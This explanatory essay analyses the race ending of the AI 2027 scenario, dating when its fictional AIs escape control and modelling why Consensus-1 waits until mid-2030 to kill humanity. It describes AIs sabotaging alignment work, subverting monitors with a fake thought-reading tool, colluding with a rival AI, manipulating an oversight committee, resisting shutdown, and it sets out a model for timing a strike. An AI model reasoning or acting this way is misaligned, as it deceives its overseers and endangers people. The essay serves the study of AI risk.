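# Why the AI in takeover stories waits before turning on humans: the delay in AI 2027 and similar scenarios

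## What happens in the AI 2027 race ending between 2027 and 2030?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take control of the world from humans. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes one in detail. It is a forecast written as a story, with dated chapters, about a fictional American company whose AI systems overtake human abilities during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI escapes effective human control around the end of 2027 but makes no open move against humanity until mid-2030. Over those two and a half years, it runs more and more of the economy, the armed forces and the government, and most people come to trust it.

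### The scenario and its status as a forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Alexander wrote in his blog post *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo left his research job at OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Alexander, a well-known blogger, turned the team's material into a readable narrative.

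The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis as a game, and comments from more than 100 people. They finished the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. In it, the company keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect. They also wanted to show how humans might stay in control, so they wrote a slowdown ending from the same branching point, though they don't recommend either ending.

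In a note they added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027, the year in the title, had been their modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of human-level general AI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for one early milestone, an AI that can do all the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, was 2030.

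The forecast in AI 2027 also becomes less certain as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI systems speed up AI research itself, and AI 2027 says progress that year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than it depicts. By October 2027, it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The entire race ending takes place in this least certain period.

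*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the pace in AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% in July. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. AI 2027 has that milestone in August 2027.

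Others doubt the date. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real research work than the scenario's curve implies. These disputes are about how soon very capable AI will exist. Settling them would not show how such an AI would behave if its goals were wrong, and the race ending's account of that behavior is conjecture.

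### Terms

A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. In the story, the company OpenBrain writes the intended goals and rules into a document called the Spec and trains its models to follow it. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. It also rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, answers that only look honest are rewarded too. As a result, Agent-4, the story's central model, ends up wanting to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid shutdown. Its predecessor, Agent-3, was misaligned too, but more mildly: it told people what they wanted to hear but did not plot against them. Agent-4 understands that its goals conflict with the company's and schemes to achieve its own.

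A *rival* is another AI system, existing or future, that has different goals from the AI in question and could thwart it. Governments and armies can also oppose an AI, but they are not rivals in this sense. The main rival in the race ending is DeepCent-2, built by OpenBrain's Chinese competitor, DeepCent.

*Decisive advantage* is short for "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defined it as enough technological and other advantages for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder must be far enough ahead of all its opponents, human and AI, to take control of the world if it tries. An AI could have a decisive advantage for years without using it, because the definition concerns what the holder can do.

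A *strike* is the AI's first open and irreversible move against humans. *Open disempowerment* is the moment when humans visibly lose control because the AI kills, conquers or overrules them. The two can happen separately. An AI might start a war and take months to win it, or overrule a government without any violence. In the race ending they happen together, in mid-2030. The *wait* is the time between decisive advantage and open disempowerment.

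### From the vote to the possible coup, October to December 2027

By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. Each copy is better at AI research than any human. AI 2027 treats the copies as a single actor, since the collective has far fewer factions than a human organisation. DeepCent is about two months behind, helped by China's theft of an earlier OpenBrain model in February.

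Agent-4 does not try to break out of its datacenter, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model if it keeps looking trustworthy, and it plans to make that model loyal to itself. Then Agent-3, which is testing Agent-4, discovers that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted subtle sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. This evidence isn't proof, but the alignment researchers write a memo setting out their concerns, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*.

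The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick changes to the Spec and the training, which remove the warning signs but not the misalignment.

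Agent-4 now works on its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 has many competing drives, and it puts off working out which ones it would endorse on reflection. Instead it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and removing threats. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027, as 400,000 copies with a shared memory. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are supposed to monitor it, but Agents 2 and 3 are too weak to do so and Agent-4 is colluding with it.

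Agent-5 starts with office politics, working out what evidence would make the committee halt the project and making sure that none appears. It also offers false reassurance. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fake tool for reading the model's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are benign. The committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy in product development, lobbying and military research. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, but the President rejects the offer.

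By December 2027 Agent-5 has become a superintelligence, which AI 2027 defines as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and nearly everyone with access does so for hours a day. It could plausibly launch an overt coup at this point, but decides against it because humans could probably still shut it down, and it cares more about reliability than speed. It keeps building influence inside existing institutions and mostly follows the rules, breaking them only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. The narrator says that, in hindsight, December was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

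### The secret understanding and the robot economy, 2028

By mid-2028, Agent-5 thinks about 200 times faster than a person, so the six months since December amount to roughly a century of activity within the collective. It controls all of OpenBrain's computing power but still needs permission for high-level decisions, which the authorities almost always give. Older models and other copies of Agent-5 are still supposed to monitor it, but it has completely subverted the monitoring system.

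OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy) shows that it would refuse malicious requests from users. AI 2027 says in a note that this particular argument is true. Many people lose their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change so well that these people are content, and tax revenue pays for generous support. People who had warned of disaster are mocked because none has come.

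DeepCent-2 is the only party that understands what is going on. In early 2028 it is mildly superhuman, and it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself if it had the chance. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, but its goals differ somewhat from Agent-5's. The two still agree to support each other's interests against the humans. AI 2027 does not give the month of this agreement.

From the outside, the next stage looks like an arms race between the United States and China. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Despite their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop, American commanders bring Agent-5 into the armed forces and the arms industry more quickly. Both countries set up special economic zones, areas with few regulations where an AI plans all production.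 Human workers build the first factories there, following detailed instructions that Agent-5 gives them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

Some of the output goes to consumers and the military, but most goes into further manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million new robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, but it doubles faster because it can trade with the much larger human economy.

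### Consensus-1 and the end of the wait, 2029 to 2030

By 2029 America and China have built up large arsenals of drones and missiles, and the rest of the world is horrified. The two governments then agree to end the buildup and replace their superintelligent AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1, whose stated purpose is the success of America, China and everyone else. The AIs proposed the idea, and they design the new system and its hardware together.

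AI 2027 explains how such a deal could hold between parties that do not trust each other. Each side replaces its old chips with new ones running the common successor, and each watches the other do it. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the converted 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its adversary's. Hiding datacenters would do little to help, because once the new AI runs on most of a country's machines, it will search for the hidden ones.

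The deal is a sincere settlement between the two AIs but a sham for the humans, because Consensus-1, which has no rival, serves the misaligned goals of both AIs.

By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded with robots and factories, and new ones open around the world. Humans realise that they are obsolete. Leaders and managers go through the motions of their jobs, and others live on a luxurious basic income. Most diseases have cures and poverty is gone. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but trust grows with each week that they don't. According to AI 2027, Consensus-1 waits an unusually long time by human standards before turning on humans because gaining more power improves its odds.

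By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and it can grow further only into areas humans control. Consensus-1 has captured government and media so thoroughly that it easily gets permission to expand there. For about three months it builds around the human population, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until it decides the remaining people are too much in the way. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then uses drones to kill the few survivors.

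The story then continues briefly to 2035. Robots spread through the solar system, and the Earth's surface fills with laboratories and datacenters. Scans of human brains and records of human genomes stay in storage.

### Dates in the race ending

AI 2027 dates some of the turning points below to the month and others only to the year. The two AIs could reach their understanding at almost any time in 2028, and the switch to Consensus-1 could come at any time in 2029 before the last months, so any interval measured from either event is uncertain by most of a year.

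| Date in the story | Event | Position of the humans |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | OpenBrain is running Agent-4, which schemes against it; researchers find warning signs | They could still shut Agent-4 down and go back to Agent-3 |
| October 2027 | The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | The committee decides, on inconclusive evidence |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally | They can read the monitoring code but cannot understand it |
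| December 2027 | Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup but judges it too risky | They could probably still "pull the plug"; last month with any plausible chance of control |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 has fully subverted the monitoring system and controls OpenBrain's computing power | They still approve major decisions, almost always as Agent-5 advises |
| 2028, no month stated | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree to support each other against the humans | They believe the two AIs are on opposing sides |
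| End of 2028 | The special economic zones produce a million new robots a month | Human workers and investors help to build the zones |
| 2029, no month stated | Consensus-1 replaces Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart | They take the deal for a peace agreement |
| Late 2029 | New zones open around the world | They know that the AIs could overpower them, and trust keeps growing |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy expands into human areas | Captured governments give permission |
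| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills humanity | Strike and open disempowerment |

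## When does the AI gain a decisive advantage, and how long does it then wait?

The wait in the race ending lasts from six months to two and a half years, depending on which event you count from. Every count ends in mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills humanity. *AI 2027* gives a specific month for only the first of the possible starting events. Each range in the table covers every month that fits the text.

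| Starting event | Date in the story | Months until mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The last month in which humans probably had any plausible chance of control ends | End of December 2027 | About 30 |
| Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring system | Mid-2028 | About 24 |
| Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree to support each other against the humans | 2028, no month stated | 18 to 30 |
| Consensus-1 replaces both AIs and has no rival | 2029, before the last months | 8 to 18 |
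| Everyone knows that the AIs would overpower humanity | Late 2029 | 6 to 9 |

The second and last rows are minimum figures. Agent-5 has beaten the monitoring system by mid-2028 and may have done so months earlier. Likewise, the AIs were probably able to overpower humanity for some time before everyone knew it.

### Does the 2028 understanding remove the rival?

The AI in the race ending can be said to neutralise its rivals and then wait for years only if its 2028 understanding with DeepCent-2 counts as neutralising DeepCent-2.

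There is a case for counting Agent-5's agreement with DeepCent-2 toward its decisive advantage. DeepCent-2 is the only party that sees what Agent-5 is doing, and after the agreement it has no reason to warn anyone. The Chinese AIs push for the same military buildup in Beijing that Agent-5 pushes for in Washington. Agent-5 also no longer has to fear that DeepCent-2 will side with humans against it.

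But DeepCent-2 still exists after the agreement, with its own goals, and China's arsenal is growing. AI 2027 attributes the 2029 merger to the two AIs not wanting to have to fight each other, so a fight must still have been possible. It also describes a careful procedure for replacing the chips on both sides, so that neither AI has to rely on the other's goodwill. Agent-5 would hardly have needed such a procedure, or had to share control of the successor, if the agreement had already made DeepCent-2 harmless. A decisive advantage requires superiority over all opponents, including other AIs, and a promise of support from an equal or near-equal doesn't provide that. During 2028 the two AIs might have been able to defeat humanity together, but nothing in the story suggests that either could have taken the world from the other.

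In *AI 2027 Response*, a collection of critical notes on the scenario, Gatlen thinks that cooperation between AIs looks "difficult and infeasible". If he is right, the 2028 understanding is a poor starting point for measuring the wait. The merger also becomes less plausible, because co-designing a successor requires more cooperation than a pact does. Without the merger there would be no Consensus-1, and the story would need another way to leave one AI in charge.

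Gatlen also expects several American companies to be in serious competition. In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it, and in July 2027 the trailing American companies release AIs that nearly match its automated coder from January. AI 2027 doesn't explain what happens to these systems in the race ending. It says only that Consensus-1 has no rival, which implies that none of the others matters by 2029.

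The merger is therefore the better starting point, and it gives a wait of about a year. The wording of AI 2027 also supports this, because the AI it describes as waiting unusually long by human standards is Consensus-1, which didn't exist before 2029. Agent-5 spent the previous year or more building up its power while DeepCent-2 was still around. No AI in the story goes more than about 18 months without a rival before the killing begins.

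An AI that thinks quickly can also do much more thinking in a year. AI 2027 doesn't give a speed for Consensus-1, but at Agent-5's 200 times human speed, it would do about 200 years of human thinking in one calendar year and about 500 in the full 30 months. Factories and robots still take calendar time to build, so faster thinking doesn't speed up construction by the same factor.

### Three thresholds in the word "takeover"

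The counts in the table differ so much partly because "takeover" can refer to three separate thresholds:

- humans can no longer steer events;
- the AI would win an open fight;
- the AI openly acts against humans.

The first threshold is the *point of no return*, after which humans can't change the outcome, whether or not they know it. The second is decisive advantage, and the third is open disempowerment. In the race ending, humans pass the point of no return around the end of 2027. An AI gains a decisive advantage in 2029, if the argument about DeepCent-2 is right, and uses it in mid-2030.

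Kokotajlo had been writing about the first of these for years before the scenario came out. In October 2020, he argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman general AI. He had career planning in mind. If a career takes a long time to produce benefits, they may arrive too late, even if no AI has visibly taken over yet.

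He went further that December in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay about why economic growth is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He argued that an AI with bad goals only has to neutralise its opposition to win, because "time is thenceforth on their side". It doesn't need robot armies, or even a puppet president. In 2020 the opposition was a small group of researchers and bloggers. If the safety method used on the AI was defective, the AI would only have to persuade powerful people that the method had worked. Many respected humans would presumably be saying so already, and the AI could support them.

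The race ending follows this pattern closely. The Oversight Committee decides that things are probably fine before Agent-5 begins to feed it reassuring evidence. By mid-2028 the people who gave warnings are mocked, and Agent-5 has reached this position mostly through ordinary lobbying and office politics.

Kokotajlo's essay also explains why humans could pass the point of no return while DeepCent-2 was still a threat to Agent-5. In his view, all unaligned AIs arguably share an interest in neutralising the humans who campaign for AI safety, even if they also compete with each other. European empires fought each other throughout their conquests, but this did not save the people they conquered.

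Kokotajlo used the same history as an example of a long gap between losing influence and losing formal control. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia still had their own rulers, but Europeans controlled them indirectly or pushed them around. Kokotajlo thought non-Western societies had already passed their point of no return by then. He warned against relying heavily on such analogies, and in a later review of the essay he wrote that he took seriously an objection to this one from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano also still expected the economy to speed up before the point of no return.

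One of the essay's invented scenarios closely resembles the delay in the race ending. A government and a technology company build a human-level AI that is extremely expensive to run and clever enough to neutralise its opposition quickly, perhaps by helping to convince the government that certain restrictions are enough to keep it safe. Humans have then passed the point of no return, but the AI still needs time to overcome those restrictions before it can do anything big.

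The point of no return is hard to date exactly. Kokotajlo expected humanity's influence to shrink gradually rather than end on a single day. In the race ending, the point of no return is arguably October 2027, when the worried researchers lose the debate and the vote, or November, when the President turns down China's offer of a pause. AI 2027 says only that December was "probably" the last month with a plausible chance. Counting from October or November would add a month or two to the 30-month figure. With any of these dates, the figure measures how long humanity was beyond rescue, and for much of that time no AI could yet be sure of winning an open fight.

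### The model in which an AI strikes as soon as it can

Discussions of AI risk often assume a simpler course of events, which has four steps:

1. Someone develops an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, whose ideal future would be very bad by human standards.
2. While it is weak, it lies about its goals so that humans don't shut it down.
3. When it is powerful enough, it suddenly strikes and takes over the world.
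4. With nobody left to restrain it, it reshapes the world to suit its goals.

In this model the AI strikes as soon as it can win, so there is no wait. Humans may think they are in charge until that moment. The race ending mostly follows this model. Agent-4 hides its goals, the AI eventually strikes without warning, and afterwards it fills the Earth with laboratories and datacenters. It differs at the third step, because the AI carries on as before after it becomes powerful enough to win.

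To test the simple model, one has to set the threshold for "powerful enough" separately from the AI's decision to strike, for example as a given chance of winning an open fight. An AI that strikes at a 60% chance will move much earlier than one that waits for 99.9%. Without a separate threshold, the model is true by definition, because one could explain any delay by saying that the AI was not yet powerful enough. For example, someone could say that Consensus-1 was not powerful enough until mid-2030.

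AI 2027 gives no such percentages, but in its account of late 2029, everyone knows that humans would be completely overpowered, and most wouldn't even resist. Consensus-1 can still improve its odds by consolidating more power. So it waits at a stage when it has a decisive advantage, on any ordinary reading, but is not yet certain to win.

The choice of model also affects what people can learn from a period of peace. If a hostile AI always strikes as soon as it can win, an AI that could win and hasn't struck is probably not hostile. People in the story reason roughly this way in 2029, when their trust grows with each quiet week. But if a hostile AI may hold back for a year or more, the quiet weeks are very weak evidence that the AI is friendly, since a patient hostile AI would look the same.

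### Is Agent-5's advantage already decisive in December 2027?

These distinctions are hardest to apply to December 2027. Agent-5's advantage sounds decisive because it could plausibly launch an overt coup that month, but humans could probably still "pull the plug", which makes it sound as though they have the advantage.

The details of the story mostly favour the humans in an open fight. In August, government and OpenBrain officials agreed on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters where anyone detects something suspicious. Agent-5 hasn't compromised the datacenter. According to a note in *AI 2027*, it could show the humans faked code, but the risk of detection would be too high. According to another note, humans still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, and a risky move might let them stop Agent-5 permanently or slow it down for a long time. Agent-5 is also a few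 months away from knowing everything important in OpenBrain and the US government, and DeepCent was only three months behind in November.

The off switch protects humans against an open coup, because a coup would give them a reason to use it. But it does almost nothing about the lobbying and persuasion that Agent-5 chooses instead, because Agent-5 works quietly and makes sure the Oversight Committee sees no reason to shut it down.

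Whether Agent-5 has a decisive advantage in December 2027 depends on what it means for an AI to take control "if it tries". If trying includes years of political work, Agent-5 probably has one, since that work succeeds in the story. But then a decisive advantage is almost the same thing as the humans' point of no return, and it is odd to say that the AI waits, because it is already carrying out a slow takeover. If trying means an open attempt with the means available at the time, Agent-5 might succeed in December but would be taking a serious risk.

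The second reading is more useful here because it distinguishes an AI that could win tomorrow from one that is only on course to win. On that reading, Agent-5's advantage isn't decisive in December 2027, because humans could still switch it off, though they are about to lose control of their future to it.

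## Why do the authors have the AI wait?

The authors have the AI wait because they think it will be more likely to win and will give up almost nothing by waiting. Note 64 of the PDF edition of *AI 2027* explains why Agent-5 doesn't launch a coup in December 2027. A risky move might let humans, who still have nuclear weapons, stop it permanently. If it started colonising space a few years later, it would lose only "a tiny sliver of the lightcone", a tiny part of everything it could ever reach. In the 2029 chapter, Consensus-1 "waits unusually long (by human standards)" because it cares so much about reliable success, and gaining more power raises its chance of winning.

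Agent-5 has an obvious reason to wait, since humans could probably still switch it off. Consensus-1 has a weaker reason, because it is already very likely to win and is waiting to improve its odds slightly.

Kokotajlo gave a shorter explanation in May 2025 in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a *New York Times* podcast episode hosted by Ross Douthat (2025). He said that misaligned AIs have to play along because humans would otherwise retrain them, and they would then never achieve what they really want. Later he said that if the company chooses an easy fix for its misaligned AI, the AIs are "biding their time" until they have enough hard power to stop pretending. This sounds like an AI that strikes once it is strong enough, but Consensus-1 keeps pretending for at least six months after it is strong enough. The interview therefore fits Agent-5's restraint better than the last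 part of the wait.

### What a few years of delay would cost

A *light cone* here means the region of space and time that something can reach from a given place and moment without travelling faster than light. An AI on Earth can't affect anything outside that region, however powerful it becomes.

The reachable region contains fewer galaxies the later one sets out, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, and each year of delay puts about three of them permanently out of reach.

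Three galaxies a year is thousands of stars every second, but only about one five-billionth of the total each year. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. The percentages are much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light. At this rate, the AI would lose fewer than a dozen of the 20 billion galaxies by waiting 30 months, the longest count of the wait.

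A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in five billion. Ord was writing about human civilisation. He had already argued in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on the risks facing humanity, that the loss of whole galaxies does not call for a "grand strategy of haste", because the relative loss is what matters, and it is slow.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating what is lost while starlight goes unused. Even on his most cautious estimate, more than ten trillion potential human lives are lost for each second of delay in colonising the local supercluster of galaxies. He still put reducing the risk of permanent failure ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. He calculated that cutting that risk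 by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Note 64 applies the same reasoning to an AI that wants the galaxies for itself, and the claim about the sliver holds up well, though it depends partly on cosmology. Ord's figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, which is the standard view, though he mentions some evidence against it. Competition from aliens could also increase the loss from delay. *AI 2027* suggests that there are probably no aliens within about fifty million light years. If civilisations on every side began expanding towards Earth from that distance today, at close to the speed of light, then by a rough calculation the AI would lose about one part in 17 million of the space it could claim for each year it waited. That is about 300 times Ord's figure but still negligible.

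The AI could lose less by waiting than the note implies, because it keeps working in the meantime. By late 2029 its drones are already speeding up the manufacturing it needs for space exploration. It also has time to design better spacecraft. The volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows with the cube of its travelling speed, so raising the top speed from 50% to 51% of the speed of light would add about 6% to that volume. Millions of years of delay would not cancel out that gain.

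### A simple model of the decision

A small model helps to show how long this argument can justify waiting. It is only an illustration. The authors don't use it, and the probabilities in it are invented. It has three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a strike would succeed;
- *h* is the *hazard*, the chance per year that the waiting AI loses its opportunity, for example because a rival appears or humans discover its plans;
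- *d* is the share of the prize that it loses with each year of delay.

Suppose that failing, or losing the opportunity, leaves the AI with nothing. If it plans to strike after *t* years, it can expect to get *p* × e^(−(*h* + *d*)*t*) of the prize, where *p* is the chance of success at that time. The second factor shrinks over time because of hazard (*h*) and delay (*d*). The AI therefore gains by waiting a little longer as long as *p*'s proportional growth rate exceeds *h* + *d*. If *h* and *d* add up to 6% a year, the AI should wait when *p* is growing at 10% a year, but strike when *p* is growing at only 3%.

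If *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.99 over 2.5 years, it grows by an average of about 8.5% a year, compounded continuously. On Ord's figures, *d* is about 0.00000002% a year, so in practice only the hazard matters. Waiting the full 2.5 years is better than striking at once as long as the hazard stays below 8.5% a year. With a hazard of 8.5%, the AI would have a 19% chance of losing its opportunity during the wait.

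The limit varies a great deal with the starting point and with how long the improvement takes:

| Rise in the chance of success | Time it takes | Hazard per year below which waiting pays | Total risk the AI can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 2.5 years | 27% | 49% |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 2.5 years | 8.5% | 19% |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 5 years | 4.3% | 19% |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 10 years | 2.1% | 19% |
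| 0.99 to 0.999 | 9 months | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The rows for five and ten years reflect a disagreement in the podcast interview. Douthat doubted that a superintelligence could build its robot factories quickly, because it would still need land and supply chains that people control. He would bet on five to ten years between having the best design for a robot plumber and having large numbers of factories making them. Kokotajlo expected it to go substantially faster. The United States took a couple of years to turn car factories into bomber factories in the Second World War, and he thought superintelligences might convert factories to make robots in less than a year, perhaps six months. If Douthat is right, the AI has to wait longer for the same improvement, so it can tolerate much less danger each year.

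These limits come from comparing only two dates, striking now and striking at the end. The best time may be in between, because the chance of success is likely to rise quickly at first and then level off. Suppose the chance of failure falls by the same proportion each year, from 20% to 1% over the 2.5 years. Then *p* grows at 30% a year at the start but only 1.2% a year by the end. With a hazard of 5% a year, the AI does best to strike after about 16 months, when its chance of success is 96%. It would wait the full 2.5 years only if the hazard were about 1.2% a year or less.

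### How well the model fits each AI

Agent-5's decision to wait in December 2027 is easy to justify. Humans can probably still shut it down, so it is far from certain to win an open fight, and a few months of lobbying will greatly improve its chances. If it starts with a 50% chance of winning, as in the first row of the table, waiting is the better choice even with a 20% chance of disaster each year.

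Consensus-1 can justify waiting only at a much lower level of risk. Once its chance of success is 0.99, waiting can't improve it by more than about 1%. If the hazard is 1% a year, a year's wait would barely break even, and only if it made victory certain. Consensus-1 waits six to nine months, from late 2029 to mid-2030, so the last row of the table is a fair guide. It would have to be confident that its yearly risk of losing control is about 1% or less. It may have grounds for that confidence, since it has no rival and has captured the governments that might oppose it. But its concern for reliability could equally have been a reason to strike in 2029, before anything could go wrong.

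An AI would lose so little of the reachable universe by waiting that it could justify a delay of two years or two thousand, so the small loss doesn't explain why it strikes when it does. Ord estimates that it would take 50 million years of delay to lose 1% of the reachable universe, so an AI that faced no hazard while it waited could reasonably spend nearly that long turning a 99% chance of winning into certainty. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 strikes when humans get in the way of its factories, and its chance of winning plays no part in the timing.

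Note 64 is also less clear about how bad failure would be. It says that after a risky move, humans might stop Agent-5 permanently or slow it down for a long time. By the note's own cosmic standard, the second outcome hardly matters, because a century's delay would lose Agent-5 about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe. A long setback is serious only if it makes permanent defeat more likely, which it probably would, since humans would then know that Agent-5 was a threat.

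An AI has less reason to be careful with its first strike if it can hide copies of itself and try again. In the model above, a failed strike ends the AI's chances. If it still had a 50% chance of winning later, its chance of eventual success would rise from 0.90 to 0.995 over the 2.5 years, instead of from 0.80 to 0.99. The highest hazard at which the full wait beats an immediate strike would then fall from 8.5% to about 4% a year.

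### Goals that make an AI patient

Bostrom's case for safety over speed requires that value adds up, so that happy lives don't count for less because many others already exist, and that a good counts equally whenever it comes. He thought his conclusion would still hold if these conditions were only partly met. An AI needs goals with a similar structure for the light cone to affect its calculations at all.

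The AIs in the story mostly have such goals. While designing its successor, Agent-4 thinks about how much it could learn if it directed the world's industrial and scientific resources. DeepCent-2, in the slowdown ending, is an even clearer example. It wants to pursue interesting research for ever while gradually colonising the stars. It bargains in secret with the American superintelligence, which in that ending shares its makers' goals. They divide the resources of space, and DeepCent-2 agrees to let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources. An AI that makes such a trade always has a use for more, so even a small improvement in its chance of winning everything is worth a great deal to it.

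An AI with modest wants, such as one that would be fully satisfied with a single datacenter and interesting problems to work on, would choose differently. It would lose even less by waiting, because it doesn't need the distant galaxies that slip out of reach in the meantime, but it would also gain little from a war. It would compare its chance of winning with its chance of keeping the datacenter peacefully. If it thinks humans are 95% likely to leave it alone, it shouldn't attack with a 90% chance of winning, but if it expects them to delete it next week, it might attack with a 40% chance. How soon it attacked would depend mainly on how safe it felt, and a credible promise to keep it running could prevent an attack altogether.

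Discounting the future affects the decision more directly. An AI that values next year's rewards 10% less than this year's has to add about ten percentage points to *d*. In the worked example, *p* grows by only 8.5% a year on average, so this AI would rather strike immediately than wait 2.5 years, even with no hazard. At a discount rate of 5%, waiting the full 2.5 years is still better than striking immediately if the hazard is below about 3.5% a year.

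An AI doesn't have to care about the distant future to be patient, though. Ord calculates that a civilisation travelling at the speed of light would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies it could ever reach. An AI that discounted the future by just 0.1% a year would give effectively no weight to galaxies it reached that late. But waiting 2.5 years would reduce the value of what it wants by only about 0.25%, so it would still wait to raise its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.99. The light cone is a vivid example, but the authors could have made the same point with a much less ambitious AI.

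The delay also depends on what the AI counts as its own survival. Bostrom argued that someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway should put more weight on speed, because people alive today will die if advanced technology comes too late to save them. A misaligned AI could be in the same position. If each copy cared about its own continued operation and expected the company to replace it within months, it would have to act before then, even if its odds of success were poor.

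*AI 2027* removes this pressure. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since it happens all the time in their ordinary work. Only the collective tries to preserve itself. When Consensus-1 replaces Agent-5, Agent-5's goals carry over, so it loses nothing it cares about. Human plotters can seldom pass on their plans so completely, and they grow old. This may be part of what the authors mean by a long wait "by human standards".

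### Would training produce such an AI?

AI 2027 says there is no consensus on what goals early human-level AIs might have, and it adopts one hypothesis to make the story concrete. In the story, training gives Agent-4 drives such as writing code that works, budgeting computing power effectively and identifying problems quickly, along with curiosity and a desire for power. A drive to solve problems quickly doesn't imply any goals about galaxies, and if anything it favours acting sooner. Agent-3 mostly does its job and doesn't think about long-term goals.

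Agent-5 is patient because its only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. A failed coup would endanger Agent-4, and Agent-5 gains nothing by rushing towards a utopia that Agent-4 hasn't designed yet. Agent-4 is unsure of its own preferences, so it has good reason to secure its options before choosing among them.

Note 64's claim that Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed follows from how Agent-4 designed it. The weaker assumption is that Agent-4, with its messy collection of drives, would reason like a patient strategist when choosing what to build. If Agent-4 had passed on its own drives instead, its successor might have grabbed whatever resources it could reach in 2027, or it might have kept doing research for OpenBrain and never planned a takeover.

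### Judging its own chances

The model also assumes that the AI knows *p*. An AI that believed its chance of success was 99% when it was 60% would see almost nothing to gain from waiting, so it would strike and fail four times in ten. An AI that underestimated its chance would keep building up strength long after it could have won, facing the hazard of each extra year for almost no benefit. Superhuman intelligence would help the AI estimate *p*, but nobody has ever carried out such a takeover, and the AI can't rehearse one against real governments.

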